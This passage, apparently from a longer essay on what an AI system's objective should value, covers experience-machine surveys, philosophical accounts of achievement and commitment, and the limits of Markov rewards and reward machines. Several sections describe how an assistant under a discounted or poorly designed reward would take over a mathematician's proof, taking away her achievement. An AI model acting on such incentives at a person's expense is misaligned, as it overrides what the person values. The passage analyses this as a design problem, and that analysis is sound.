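The philosopher Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's students had good reasons to stay. Anyone who leaves loses the friends, family and home she has always known, and it is rational to want to keep them. Smith surveyed people of different ages and backgrounds in two countries. When he stressed that those who left would have to start life over, 71 per cent chose to stay. In another version, the people and places would exist again outside. His results suggest that the prospect of losing them may make the bias look considerably larger than it is. Weijers accepts this but thinks some of the bias remains.

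### How much of the refusal could be bias

Weijers tried to remove status quo bias toward either reality or the experience machine. He asked students to advise a stranger named Boris, who has discovered that he has spent half his life in reality and half in the machine without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must choose reality or the machine permanently, and he will not remember choosing. Neither is his status quo, since he has lived both lives, and the students have less at stake because they are advising someone else.

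Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 54.5 per cent of respondents told Boris to choose the machine. Weijers mentions 77 respondents in a note, which makes that 42 people and, allowing for the margin of error, puts the share between roughly 43 and 66 per cent. The share choosing reality was 38 percentage points lower than with Nozick's wording, falling from 84 to 45 per cent. In slides, Weijers rounds the fall to 40 points and attributes 16 to removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story, 12 to choosing on a stranger's behalf and 12 to neutralising the status quo.

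De Brigard's figures allow a different estimate. Let r be the percentage who would choose reality if nobody had the bias, and b the number of points by which the bias moves people towards the life they already have. In Nozick's case, that life is the real one. In De Brigard's, it is the machine. So

r + b = 84 and r − b = 54,

which gives r = 69 and b = 15. Fifteen points out of 84 is 18 per cent of the refusals. The table sets this beside the other estimates.

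| Comparison with Nozick's wording | Percentage points removed | Share of refusals explained |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, status quo step only | 12 | 14% |
| De Brigard, real life not described | 15 | 18% |
| De Brigard, real life "not at all like" this one | 21 | 25% |
| Weijers, all changes together | 38 | 46% |

These rough figures suggest that status quo bias could explain between a seventh and a quarter of the refusals, and that everything Weijers removed could explain a little under half. The De Brigard rows compare American undergraduates with Weijers's students, and Weijers warns that differences between the groups could account for some of the gap. The estimates from these rows also depend on the bias being equally strong in both directions and on the two cases offering similar pleasures. The last row includes effects unrelated to the status quo, so it is better read as an upper limit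 on the share that status quo bias explains.

The remaining refusals are hard to explain as bias. Boris's machine is "vastly more enjoyable and varied" than reality, but 45 per cent of students thought reality would be better for him. A hedonist would have to say that these students misread the question or were wrong about what is good for him.

### Real people and real striving

Weijers later tested how far relationships explain the refusals. In a second version of his 2018 survey, 101 people were asked to imagine that all their friends and family had already gone into machines of their own. Respondents could never meet them again, in reality or in a machine, but would experience enhanced versions of them by connecting. Refusals fell from 58 to 32 per cent, a relative drop of 45 per cent.

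The figures in *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) don't quite support its conclusion that people matter more to us than reality does. The first group could stay with their actual friends or enter a machine with convincing copies of them, and most stayed. If they stayed to be with their actual friends, they valued something beyond experience, since the machine also offered the experience of friendship. For the second group, the friends were gone, so staying out of the machine meant being lonely. Even someone who cares deeply about reality may not accept loneliness to stay in it. The second group's answers show that people value contact with reality less when they would be alone.

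Weijers is also unsure whether to call the wish to keep existing relationships a bias or a reasonable preference. He suggests the answer may depend on whether people want the relationships to actually continue or only want to experience them as continuing. His two surveys cannot settle this, because the second changes both who is in the real life and how pleasant that life would be.

Achievement has had less attention than friendship. The closest thing to a test is an incidental change of wording between two of Weijers's surveys. When he first tried the Boris case in 2011, he wrote that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions" and strove for their goals. In 2012 he wrote that it only felt as if they did, and that they "didn't really do these things". Support for the machine was 60 per cent in 2011 (75 of 124) and 54.5 per cent in 2012. We would expect such a drop if people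 care about really doing things, but groups of this size would often differ by six points by chance. A proper test would give the two wordings to the same pool of people at the same time.

### When the pleasures are equal

Rowland noticed that Weijers's result is compatible with rejecting hedonism. Someone can think that contact with reality is good for people but that a large gain in pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's prison story suggests that many people think this way, since far fewer said they would leave the machine for a prison than for Monaco.

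Rowland rewrote the Boris case to remove the difference in pleasure. In the new version, Boris has had half of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine and half in real life, and both futures would be equally happy. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 told Boris to choose the real life. Of the other eight, seven either seemed from their explanations to have ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

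The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is too quick to dismiss this study for offering no option to say that the lives were equally good. People who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two boxes, and Rowland also asked everyone to explain their answer. Only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself. The freebie problem is a stronger objection and would explain why some people ticked the box for reality, but a respondent who chose reality only as a precaution would have little reason to write that it matters in itself.

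Combining the two Boris cases gives a crude estimate of how much people value contact with reality. About 90 per cent of Rowland's respondents answered as if it had some value, and about 45 per cent of Weijers's answered as if it were worth more than the machine's extra pleasure. If the two groups were alike, roughly 45 per cent of people would think that contact with reality is worth something, but less than a vastly more enjoyable life. The groups were not alike, and Rowland also changed other details of the story. Even so, the view that many people value reality to this limited degree fits both surveys better than the view that everyone is a hedonist with a bias, or the view that no amount of pleasure could make up for losing contact with reality.

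### Pills and a machine for everyone

Hindriks and Douven suspected that people reject the experience machine partly because of the tank and the electrodes. When they replaced the machine with a pill that supplies the pleasant experiences, acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pill also changes the question, because someone who takes it still perceives the world as it is. Her feelings no longer fit her circumstances, but she still knows where she is and who is with her. The rise may therefore show that people object less to unearned pleasure than to a false world.

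Their other pill improves a person's overall functioning, and 89 per cent were willing to take it. This result counts against the view that status quo bias explains nearly everything, since a pill that makes someone more capable also greatly changes her present life. People seem ready to alter themselves when they will still be the ones doing things afterwards. A hedonist can reply that more capable people usually enjoy life more, and the experiment does not rule that out.

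In 2021, Kelly Inglis removed the virtual world from the thought experiment. In her scenario, every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant high, like heroin. She asked respondents at a Chinese university whether this would be a good future that we should want to achieve, and 5.3 per cent said yes. Their answers are close to what an AI system would need to know when deciding whether to bring about such a world. They are less useful as a test of hedonism about well-being, because a question about everyone's future invites moral judgements, and some respondents may have found the bliss dull or disgusting despite being told how good it feels.

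### Happiness against other goods

Economists have also used surveys about ordinary choices to test whether people choose what they expect to make them happiest. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones surveyed about 2,700 people, including patients in a Denver waiting room, respondents to a national telephone survey and students at Cornell University. One question compared a job that pays $80,000 and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep with one that pays $140,000 and leaves time for six. Respondents said which job they thought would make them happier and which they would choose.

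The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average, though agreement varied considerably with the scenario and the measure of happiness. Benjamin and his colleagues found that the disagreements were systematic. After allowing for predicted happiness, people tended to favour options they expected to give them a stronger sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status. Predicted happiness was still the best single predictor of their choices.

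In roughly one case in six, people said they would choose something other than what they thought would make them happiest. This is evidence against the idea that people pursue only their own happiness, but it has less bearing on experientialism, because a sense of purpose is itself an experience. The mathematician has as strong a sense of purpose in history B, where her proof contains a hidden error, as in history A. A happier family is a better example of something she might want beyond her own experience, although a system could provide it entirely by improving other people's experiences.

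Matthew Adler, Paul Dolan and Georgios Kavetsos compared happiness with other goods more directly in *Would you choose to be happy?* (2017). They asked large samples of people in Britain and the United States to trade levels of happiness against levels of income, physical health, family, career success or education. Except for health, people on average put happiness ahead of every other good on the list, including career success and education, the two nearest to achievement.

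That result counts against the view that achievement usually matters more than feeling good. It doesn't show that achievement has no value, since a good can rank below happiness and still be worth having. "Career success" is also a poor stand-in for what the mathematician wants, because a person can have a successful career without finishing anything she cares about, and a novelist can finish her book and earn nothing from it.

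### What such answers can support

Surveys bear on the truth of hedonism only indirectly. The argument from choice would lose its evidence if bias explained every refusal, but the figures suggest that bias doesn't explain them all. Even a unanimous survey, though, could resemble a survey of Silverstein's smokers. Rowland's respondents addressed well-being more directly, because they judged what would be best for Boris, and a hedonist has to explain why so many of them were wrong.

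For a system that learns from people, what they say they value is part of the data whether or not they are right. Its designers would have to decide which question to ask. De Brigard asked students what they would do, while Weijers asked what would be best for Boris, and a person can sensibly answer those questions differently. The designers would also have to decide whom to ask, and when. In Weijers's first 2018 survey, people who had felt more depressed during the past week were more willing to enter the machine, although he cautions that he tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number. If the link is real, a system that asked someone while she felt depressed could learn a preference that she would reject once she felt better.

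Status quo bias, which a designer might reasonably want to filter out as an error, is a harder problem. One woman might turn down a better life because she won't leave her husband or abandon a half-written book, and another because she merely dislikes change. Both would give the same answer in Weijers's surveys, so a system that corrected for the bias in both answers would override the first woman's commitments.

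## What achievement and creative work require of an objective

Someone who turns down a better life because she won't abandon a half-written book wants to finish that book herself. An objective can give weight to her wish only if it distinguishes writing a book from just getting one, so its designers need an account of achievement. Philosophers wrote little about it before the 2000s. Three accounts have been influential since then, and they differ on cases that a capable assistant would often encounter.

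### Effort, complexity and one's own goals

Gwen Bradford gives the fullest account of achievement in her book *Achievement*, which she summarises in *Featured Philosop-her* (Bradford 2016). She defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a product. The product can be worthless. Being on top of Everest has no value in itself, but a climber who gets there has achieved something, while a passenger who arrives by helicopter hardly has. On her view, a thing is difficult because of the effort it takes. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most other people.

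Bradford uses perfectionism to explain why difficulty can make something better, even though people usually avoid it. Perfectionism is the theory that it is good to exercise characteristically human capacities, such as reason, and she counts the will among them. Difficult activities exercise the will, and competent ones exercise reason. She thinks that when both combine in one process that leads to one product, the whole is worth more than its parts would be separately.

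Thomas Hurka also holds that difficulty makes achievements valuable, but he thinks much of that difficulty lies in the structure of what a person does. In his half of *Games and the Good* (2006, with John Tasioulas), he argues that people in the experience machine lack a "rational connection to reality". Knowledge is the theoretical side of this connection and achievement is the practical side. His deliberately artificial measure of achievement gives one unit for each goal a person reaches other than by luck, plus one more for every other goal she reached as a means to it.

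Suppose a theorem rests on two lemmas, and each lemma on two calculations. The calculations are worth 1 each, the lemmas 3 each and the theorem 7, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated successes would be worth only 7. The model has no rule for the case where an assistant does the four calculations. If only the goals that the mathematician reaches herself count, the lemmas fall to 1 each and the theorem to 3, for a total of 5. If calculations done on her behalf count too, the total stays at 17. The head of a laboratory might well prefer the second rule, and a designer would have to choose one.

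According to Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, Simon Keller holds that reaching one's goals through one's own efforts makes one's life better in one respect, and that this benefit increases with the effort required. Keller accepts that this holds even for irrational, immoral or self-destructive goals. His account is close to a desire theory, except that a wish that comes true without the person's efforts does not count as an achievement.

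All three accounts favour history A, in which the mathematician proves her theorem, over C and D, in which the assistant proves it. They differ on cases where success is lucky or easy.

### Luck and ease

Winning the lottery isn't an achievement, and neither is stumbling on a cure for cancer. *Succeeding Competently* (von Kriegstein, 2019) examines two accounts of the competence that such successes lack. One, Bradford's, measures competence by a person's justified true beliefs about how her actions bring about the result, weighted by how much of the causal chain they cover, as a share of all such beliefs she could have had. Von Kriegstein gives two counterexamples. Rudy drives well but thinks that AA batteries power his car, and a course on engines would not improve his driving. Ben knows everything about cars but has never been in one, so he isn't a competent driver at all.

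Hurka holds that achievement requires a justified belief that one will succeed. Von Kriegstein objects that this excludes Karl, an excellent philosophy student who never expects to get his doctorate but does. It also excludes Karl's cousin Carla, who is just as able, though senior philosophers have told her for years that she isn't. Both clearly achieve something. So a system could not use an exam or a question about confidence to determine whether someone is competent.

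Von Kriegstein proposes that a person reaches a goal competently only if her actions make success likely and she acts that way for this reason. Bradford had rejected a similar test because some real achievements are improbable, such as winning a race against many very skilled runners. If ten equally good runners compete, each has about one chance in ten. We could say that the winner's running made a fast time likely and that luck gave her the victory. A similar explanation is harder to give for a mathematician who solves a famous problem that nearly everyone as able as she is fails to solve.

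The skill must also bring about the result. Von Kriegstein imagines a skilled archer who has every reason to expect a hit. A noise startles her as she lets go, the arrow flies at the wrong angle, and a gust of wind carries it to the target. Her skill doesn't explain the hit.

Accounts that require effort also have trouble with feats that take none. Suppose a virtuoso plays a Paganini caprice flawlessly and with no effort. Bradford accepts that the performance is not an achievement for him, though it is one by the standards of other talented violinists. A defender of her account could add that his years of practice were an achievement. Hirji thinks the ease is part of what he has achieved, because it shows how far he has developed his ability. If he injured his wrist just before the concert, he would achieve less than if he had played, although his training would be the same. Hurka's account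 fits this case better, since the caprice demands precision and skill however it feels to play. A system that scored achievements by effort alone would give a mathematician less credit for each theorem as she became better at proving them.

Bradford's account also implies that a child who solves a simple equation may achieve as much as a mathematician who discovers a proof, if they try equally hard. Hirji discusses a revision, also by von Kriegstein, that adds a second kind of difficulty, measured by how likely an average adult would be to fail. She objects that someone who runs a mile soon after losing a leg would get no credit for this second kind, because an average adult can run a mile, even though the lost leg is what makes the run so hard. *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) defends a competitive reading of difficulty and faces the objection that people also value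 private struggles.

### Failure and pointless feats

The mathematician works as hard and as skilfully in history B as in history A, and the two histories differ only by a fault in a computer check. If an achievement is valuable because it exercises the will and reason, B seems to contain nearly everything of value in A. von Kriegstein (2024) raises this problem for a perfectionist theory of well-being, arguing that achievement requires success and that the theory isn't sensitive enough to the difference between success and failure. Bradford can reply that B lacks the unity of a process with its intended product, but then that unity, rather than the effort, has to account for the whole difference in value.

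Hirji's account handles B better. Like Bradford, she requires a product and competence, but she replaces difficulty with the condition that the activity tests the limit of one of the person's capacities. Some capacities reach their limit only when the person succeeds. In her example, a talented scientist fails to discover a cure because a jealous colleague has contaminated her samples. She is not to blame, but she has not fully exercised her ability as a scientist. The same seems true of a mathematician whose proof fails because of a faulty program.

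People admire heroic failures, though often for something they achieved along the way. Ernest Shackleton never crossed Antarctica, but after the ice crushed his ship he got everyone who had been aboard home alive. The mathematician in B may have proved lemmas that do not depend on the faulty check. An objective that recorded only whether she reached her final goal would leave out those lemmas.

Pointless feats are the opposite test, since the person succeeds at something not worth doing. Washing clothes by hand with a washboard is difficult, so it is an achievement on Bradford's account. She accepts this and points to hobbies. People bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, and what they choose to do in their free time is evidence of what they find worth doing for its own sake. She adds that most people have more valuable achievements to pursue than laundry. Hurka can say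 instead that laundry is worth little because it repeats the same few tasks. For those who think that difficulty cannot improve a genocide, he offers the weaker claim that difficulty adds value only to activities with good or neutral aims.

Hurka's main example is games. He uses the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts a rule against it because she wants to play golf. A farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game. In Suits's utopia, where people can have anything on request, one character builds houses by carpentry because it takes more skill. Hurka (2019) concludes that life there would consist mainly of playing games.

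An assistant that can prove theorems puts the mathematician in a similar position. If she keeps working without it, she is overcoming an obstacle she could avoid. Bradford and Hurka can both say that her proof would still be an achievement. But she may find that disappointing if she took up the problem because nobody knew the answer rather than because she wanted a challenge.

Others doubt that achievement is what makes games valuable. Tasioulas argues in his reply to Hurka that the main good in games is play. In *Defending Games*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen agrees with Hurka that the value has some special relationship to the struggle, but he thinks it can also lie in aesthetic experience, education or fitness. An experience-based objective can count the value of games to the extent that it lies in what the struggle is like for the player.

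### Making something new

Creative work adds questions about the product, including whose it is. A novelist might invent the plot and let an assistant write the sentences, or write every sentence for a plot the assistant supplied. Mathematicians divide their work similarly, into choosing the problem, finding a strategy, filling in the steps and checking them. None of the three accounts gives a rule for dividing the credit, so a single entry for "author" would leave out most of what a designer needs to know.

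Originality can mean that the maker didn't copy the work or that nobody had made it before. The first sense depends on how she worked, and the second on what everyone else has done. If an AI company had announced a stronger result a week before Stadlmann's paper on prime gaps appeared, Stadlmann's reasoning would have been as original in the first sense but less original in the second. Working out the proof would have been the same achievement, though the paper would have added less to mathematics. Someone who badly wanted to be first would also have lost something she cared about.

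Philosophers also disagree about whether the quality of the finished work affects the value of making it. Hurka treats games as the purest case of a value that lies entirely in the process. Bradford allows that a good product adds value to an achievement, but not to what she calls its essential value, which comes from features that every achievement has. She supports this by comparing two novelists who write equally good books. One has the usual frustrations, while the other loses his wife, his house and his dog and finds the writing agonising. She thinks the second achieves more, and that only the difficulty can explain why.

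Hirji answers with an example adapted from Virginia Woolf. William and Judith are equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William gets an education and time to write, and produces masterpieces. Judith has to do housework, marries against her will and writes only a few middling sonnets. If she struggles more than he does, Bradford's account implies that her achievement has more essential value than his, and more than it would have had if she had been free to write better poems. Bradford can reply that it is remarkable for Judith to have written anything. Hirji agrees, but she regards this as an achievement of will. Judith has still lost the chance of a creative achievement, because she could fully exercise her talent only by writing good poems.

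This disagreement matters for an objective because a system that raised its score by making people's achievements more difficult could treat Judith's housework as an improvement. Hirji's distinction between difficulties that belong to an activity, such as finding the right word for a poem, and those that merely get in its way, such as finding an hour without chores, would help to prevent this. The system would therefore have to record where a difficulty came from as well as how great it was.

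A good poem can also benefit its readers, whoever wrote it. An objective should count that benefit separately from the poet's achievement, because the two can conflict. If an assistant wrote better poems in Judith's place, her readers would benefit, but she would have no achievement.

### Work or delegate

To count achievement, an objective needs at least four kinds of fact: who did what, how hard it was and why, whether the person's skill caused the result, and whether the result is genuine. These facts concern what happened and what caused it, and the final state of the world may not show any of them.

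Suppose an assistant can already prove the mathematician's theorem. If it chooses *work*, it leaves the problem to her and she proves the theorem in ten years. If it chooses *delegate*, it hands her a proof at once. Both choices end with the theorem proved, so a reward of 10 for that end state gives both a score of 10 and gives the assistant no reason to prefer either.

In practice the tie would probably break in favour of delegating. Designers often discount later rewards, and at 5 per cent a year a reward of 10 in ten years' time is worth 10 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 6.0. Suppose the end state also records who proved the theorem, and the objective adds a bonus b if she did. *Work* then scores 0.599 × (10 + b), which exceeds the 10 for delegating only if b is more than about 6.7. With a bonus of 8 it scores 10.8, and the assistant lets her prove the theorem herself. Recording authorship makes it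 possible for the assistant to prefer *work*, but it will do so only if the bonus is large enough.

The designer could also have given the bonus at the start, when the assistant chose *work*, but that would reward the choice even if she never proved anything. To reward her for a success that is her own, the system needs a record at the end of what happened earlier, which is awkward to provide in standard reinforcement learning.

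### Rewards without memory

Reinforcement learning usually describes the world as a series of states and assumes the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken, not on how that state came about. A photograph of a chessboard lacks this property, because it doesn't show whether the king has moved and so whether castling is still legal. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the state that follows.

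To see what such a reward can't do, divide the proof into two halves. For each half the assistant can choose *work* or *delegate*, and the state records only how many halves are complete. Ignore discounting, and suppose that the bonus of 8 depends on her having proved the whole theorem. Write w₁ and w₂ for the rewards for *work* on the first and second halves, and d₁ and d₂ for *delegate*. We want:

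w₁ + w₂ = 18
w₁ + d₂ = 10
d₁ + w₂ = 10
d₁ + d₂ = 10

Adding the first and last lines gives 28 for the sum of all four rewards, but adding the middle two gives 20, so no Markov reward can produce these scores. No Markov reward can produce the same ranking with different numbers either, because if the last three plans tie, then w₁ = d₁ and w₂ = d₂, and the first plan ties with them.

The problem arises because the value of proving one half depends on who proved the other. If she earned 4 points for each half she proved, regardless of who proved the other, a Markov reward would be enough. But Bradford thinks an achievement is worth more than the sum of its parts, and in Hurka's model a theorem gains value from the earlier goals that led to it. Both views give reasons to take history-dependent value seriously.

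| Plan for the two halves | Reward on the end state | 4 points for each half she proves | Bonus of 8 for the whole proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, work | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| Work, delegate | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Delegate, work | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Delegate, delegate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Can a Markov reward produce these scores? | Yes | Yes | Not without memory |

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that such limits apply to more than one kind of task. A designer might specify a task as a set of acceptable policies (rules that pick an action in each state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole sequences of states and actions. For each format, they show that some tasks in some environments cannot be captured by any Markov reward. In one example, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The robot's state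 gives its position but not the direction it has been moving.

Another of their examples has two states and requires a different action in each. The mathematician's equivalent would be an agreement that she and the assistant each prove one half, no matter which. If both ways of sharing the work score 18, the scores of the two plans in which one party does everything must add up to 36. At least one of those plans must then score 18 or more, so a reward that makes both ways of sharing optimal makes at least one way of not sharing just as good.

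Abel and colleagues also tested random tasks, drawing 200 sets of acceptable policies at a time, mostly for small environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no Markov reward that could capture them. They give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a finite environment or reports that none exists. Some tasks, however, have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

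*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes clear that these results are about rewards that are Markov in a given set of states. A designer can avoid many of them by changing the states or the reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies, which always pick the same action in the same state. For the two-part proof, we could keep a separate score for each half and accept only plans in which she earns both.

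### Adding memory

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) offers a more direct solution. A reward machine has a finite number of internal states, which change when certain events occur and determine the reward for what happens next. In the paper's example, a robot earns 1 point for delivering coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in one state, moves to a second when the robot picks up the coffee, and gives the reward when the robot reaches the office. If the robot steps on a decoration along the way, the machine stops and gives no reward.

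The mathematician's machine needs two internal states, "all hers so far" and "the assistant has contributed". It starts in the first and moves permanently to the second if the assistant supplies either half. When the theorem is complete, the machine gives a reward of 18 if the assistant has contributed nothing and 10 otherwise. These scores depend on history, so no Markov reward based on the state of the proof alone could produce them. The reward becomes Markov once the state also includes the machine's internal state, so ordinary learning methods apply.

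This machine also creates a bad incentive. Once the assistant has supplied the first half, the bonus is gone and every remaining plan yields 10. If she would need five years for the second half, leaving it to her is worth only 7.7 after discounting, so the assistant finishes the proof itself. A machine with more internal states could still reward her contribution to the second half. But a finite machine cannot keep an unlimited count, so for projects of unlimited length it could not always determine whether she or the assistant had contributed more steps. It could do so for projects with a fixed maximum length, but it would need many more states.

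### Detecting authorship, effort and skill

Achievement can therefore be part of an objective, but giving the reward machine accurate information is harder. A reward machine relies on a labelling function, which *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) describes as determining which events are taking place at each moment. This is easy in the coffee example, because the robot breaks a decoration whenever it enters certain squares. It is much less clear when an assistant has contributed to a proof. The assistant might supply a whole lemma, say that an approach looks promising, or fail to mention that another approach is hopeless. Few people would be credited with achievements of their own if the label counted all of these as contributions. But if it counted only complete lemmas, the assistant could guide someone through every step without this counting as a contribution.

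Effort is no easier to detect. Bradford does not analyse the concept, and the obvious substitutes measure it poorly. If we counted hours at a desk, Judith would get little credit, because her main struggle is getting to the desk, while a daydreamer would get a lot. Even a good measure of effort would miss a virtuoso's achievement, which shows in how little effort he needs.

Skill is a deeper problem because it depends on what someone would have done in other circumstances. A careful mathematician would have noticed a slip on page 40 that a careless one would have missed, but if neither makes the slip, their histories may look identical. Abel and colleagues describe a similar case in which two policies differ only in what they prescribe for a state the system never reaches, so no reward can separate them. Memory doesn't help when the histories are the same. The system would have to estimate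 the mathematician's skill from her other work and treat that estimate as part of the state.

A labelling function can also fail to detect whether the result is genuine. In history B, the computer check reports that the proof is complete. A labelling function that relies on the check therefore records a theorem proved by her alone, and the machine gives a reward of 18, as in A.

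## What commitment requires of an objective

A translator promised a dying friend that she would finish his English translation of a Hungarian priest's diary from the 1950s. He had spent years on it and left about half undone. He had no family, no publisher is waiting for the manuscript, and nobody else knows about the promise. She finds the diary dull and could earn more from other work, but she still works on it two evenings a week.

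Unlike the mathematician, who wants to prove her theorem, the translator doesn't particularly want to translate the diary. She does it because she said she would. An experience-based objective leaves out whether she really finishes, just as it left out who proved the theorem. A preference-based objective seems to do better because it can count whatever she prefers, but it is unclear what "prefers" means when someone chooses what she expects to be worse for her.

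### Sen on sympathy and commitment

The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known account of such choices in *Rational Fools* (1977), which criticises economists for assuming that people act only from self-interest and separates sympathy from commitment. Your concern for people being tortured is sympathy if hearing about it makes you sick. It is commitment if hearing about it leaves you no worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Acting on sympathy is still egoistic in one sense, because helping others also relieves your own suffering. Commitment, Sen writes, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

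Sen illustrates this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says he would have taken the small one, and the second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, enjoying the other's pleasure in the large one, he would have lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment to some idea of fairness.

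On Sen's narrow definition, a person acts from commitment when she chooses something that she believes will leave her with less welfare than another available option. This excludes people who misjudge the consequences. It also excludes the translator if dropping the diary would make her feel so guilty that finishing it is better for her overall. Sen therefore offers a broader definition, which includes her if she would have made the same choice in at least one situation where it was no longer best for her. For example, if she would finish the translation even after taking a pill that removed the guilt, she is committed. Sen admits that this is hard to establish, even in one's own case, because people often don't know what they would do if things were different.

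Many economists avoid the problem by defining preference in terms of choice. Someone who takes x and rejects y reveals a preference for x, and her utility is just a number that represents these preferences. Sen points out that a consistent egoist, a consistent altruist and a consistent militant all maximise their own utility in this "enchanted world of definitions". Designers of an AI system that infers utility from choices can adopt this definition without noticing. If they then treat utility as welfare, the system will rate the translator's life as going best when she spends her evenings on the diary.

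Sen proposes giving a person several rankings of her options and then ranking those rankings. The translator would have one ranking for her welfare, including what she gains or loses through sympathy, one for her interests with sympathy left out, one for the choices she actually makes, and one for what she thinks is morally best. She might put the moral ranking at the top, followed by her actual choices, her welfare and finally her isolated interests. Her behaviour would reveal at most the ranking behind her choices, so Sen concludes that evidence of commitment has to come partly from "introspection and discussion". Ranking the rankings can also express a wish to have different tastes, such as liking vegetarian food more. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) adds that such a wish can affect what someone does, as when she orders the vegetarian dish although she would enjoy the lamb more.

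Sen thinks commitment seldom matters when people buy things for themselves, and matters much more in voting, paying for public goods and working. Training data drawn mainly from purchases would therefore contain few examples of commitment.

### Hausman's single ranking

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, agrees with Sen in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005) that economists cannot define preference by choice and that one notion of preference cannot capture everything that influences what people do. But he thinks economists should keep a single notion and study the many factors that determine it. On his view, to prefer x to y is to rank x above y after considering everything relevant to the choice, including duties and promises. The translator therefore prefers to finish the diary, even though finishing is worse for her.

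Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, still defends this view against several critics and calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable". Thoma (2023), in *Reply to Hausman*, argues that the best explanations of behaviour often cite partial evaluations, which concern particular aspects of the options. "She promised him" is one such explanation, and it is more informative than saying that she ranks one whole future above another.

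On Hausman's account, the translator's ranking can predict and guide her choices, and he and Sen agree that it doesn't measure her welfare. Either of them could tell an assistant to help with the diary. They disagree about how much a designer should record. A second translator might have the same ranking today, with finishing at the top, but only because she dreads feeling guilty. If a therapist cured her guilt, she would stop, while the first translator would carry on. Hausman can explain this difference by the factors behind each ranking, but a system advising both women would then need to record those factors too.

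### Projects, new reasons and things without a price

In essays from the 1970s, Bernard Williams described "ground projects", the projects and attachments that give a person a reason to go on living. Under utilitarianism, such a project is one source of satisfaction among others, and the person should give it up whenever total satisfaction would be higher without it. Williams thought this unreasonable, because a person without any such project would have little reason to care about the total or to stay alive to raise it.

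The diary is hardly a ground project, since the translator would have plenty to live for without it. Literary translation might be one, or her friendship with the man who died. The promise would then get some of its importance from that larger project, which an objective that scored each promise separately would leave out. Williams also knew that projects can be hard on other people. He discussed a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art. Even if painting is this man's reason to live, an assistant shouldn't necessarily help him leave.

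Ruth Chang argues that committing to something can create a reason that wasn't there before. She starts from options that are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal either, because a small improvement to one would not make it better than the other. Suppose that at twenty-five the translator had to choose between translating and teaching, and another $500 a year for teaching would not have made it the better option. On Chang's view, she could give herself a new reason to translate by putting her will behind it. A value learner could not have found her real preference at that age, because it did not exist yet.

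According to Chang, the will can create reasons only where a person's other reasons leave the choice open, so nobody can make a terrible option good by committing to it. When a commitment involves nobody else, it is harder to explain what would stop the person from cancelling those reasons the next morning. A promise is firmer in this respect because it gives someone else a claim that the promiser can't cancel on her own.

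Joseph Raz went further in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), arguing that part of having some loyalties is refusing to compare them with money. Many people would take a job that kept them away from a husband or wife for a month, but would be offended if a stranger offered them the same money just to spend a month apart. Raz thinks that someone who saw nothing wrong with the stranger's offer would not fully understand what it is to be married. An economist may object that everyone who moves to another city for a better salary puts a price on the friends left behind, whether or not they admit it. Raz can accept that people make such choices but deny that the salary replaces the friends. This reply is a problem for a value learner, which can observe the move but not how the person thinks about it.

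### How a learner puts a price on the promise

Suppose a system has to learn what the promise is worth to the translator. Publishers have offered her four jobs, with fees of $5,000, $10,000, $20,000 and $40,000, and she refused them all. Each job would have taken up all her evenings, so accepting any of them would have meant giving up the diary for good.

The most common model of choice for this purpose is Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise. It allows for mistakes but makes costly ones rarer. The probability of each choice is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its expected utility, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Write w for the value of the promise and m for the fee, both in thousands of dollars, and set β to 1. Then

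P(she accepts) = eᵐ / (eᵐ + eʷ) = 1 / (1 + eʷ⁻ᵐ).

Her refusals cannot fix w by themselves. A higher w always makes them more probable, so the best fit is an infinite price. A practical learner avoids this by starting with some assumption about how much promises are usually worth. Say that it assumes an average of 20, with higher values exponentially less likely. The most probable value of w is then where one more unit of w would gain as much in fit as it loses in initial plausibility. The three lower offers hardly matter at that point, which leaves

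1 / (1 + eʷ⁻⁴⁰) = 1/20, so eʷ⁻⁴⁰ = 19 and w = 40 + ln 19 ≈ 42.9.

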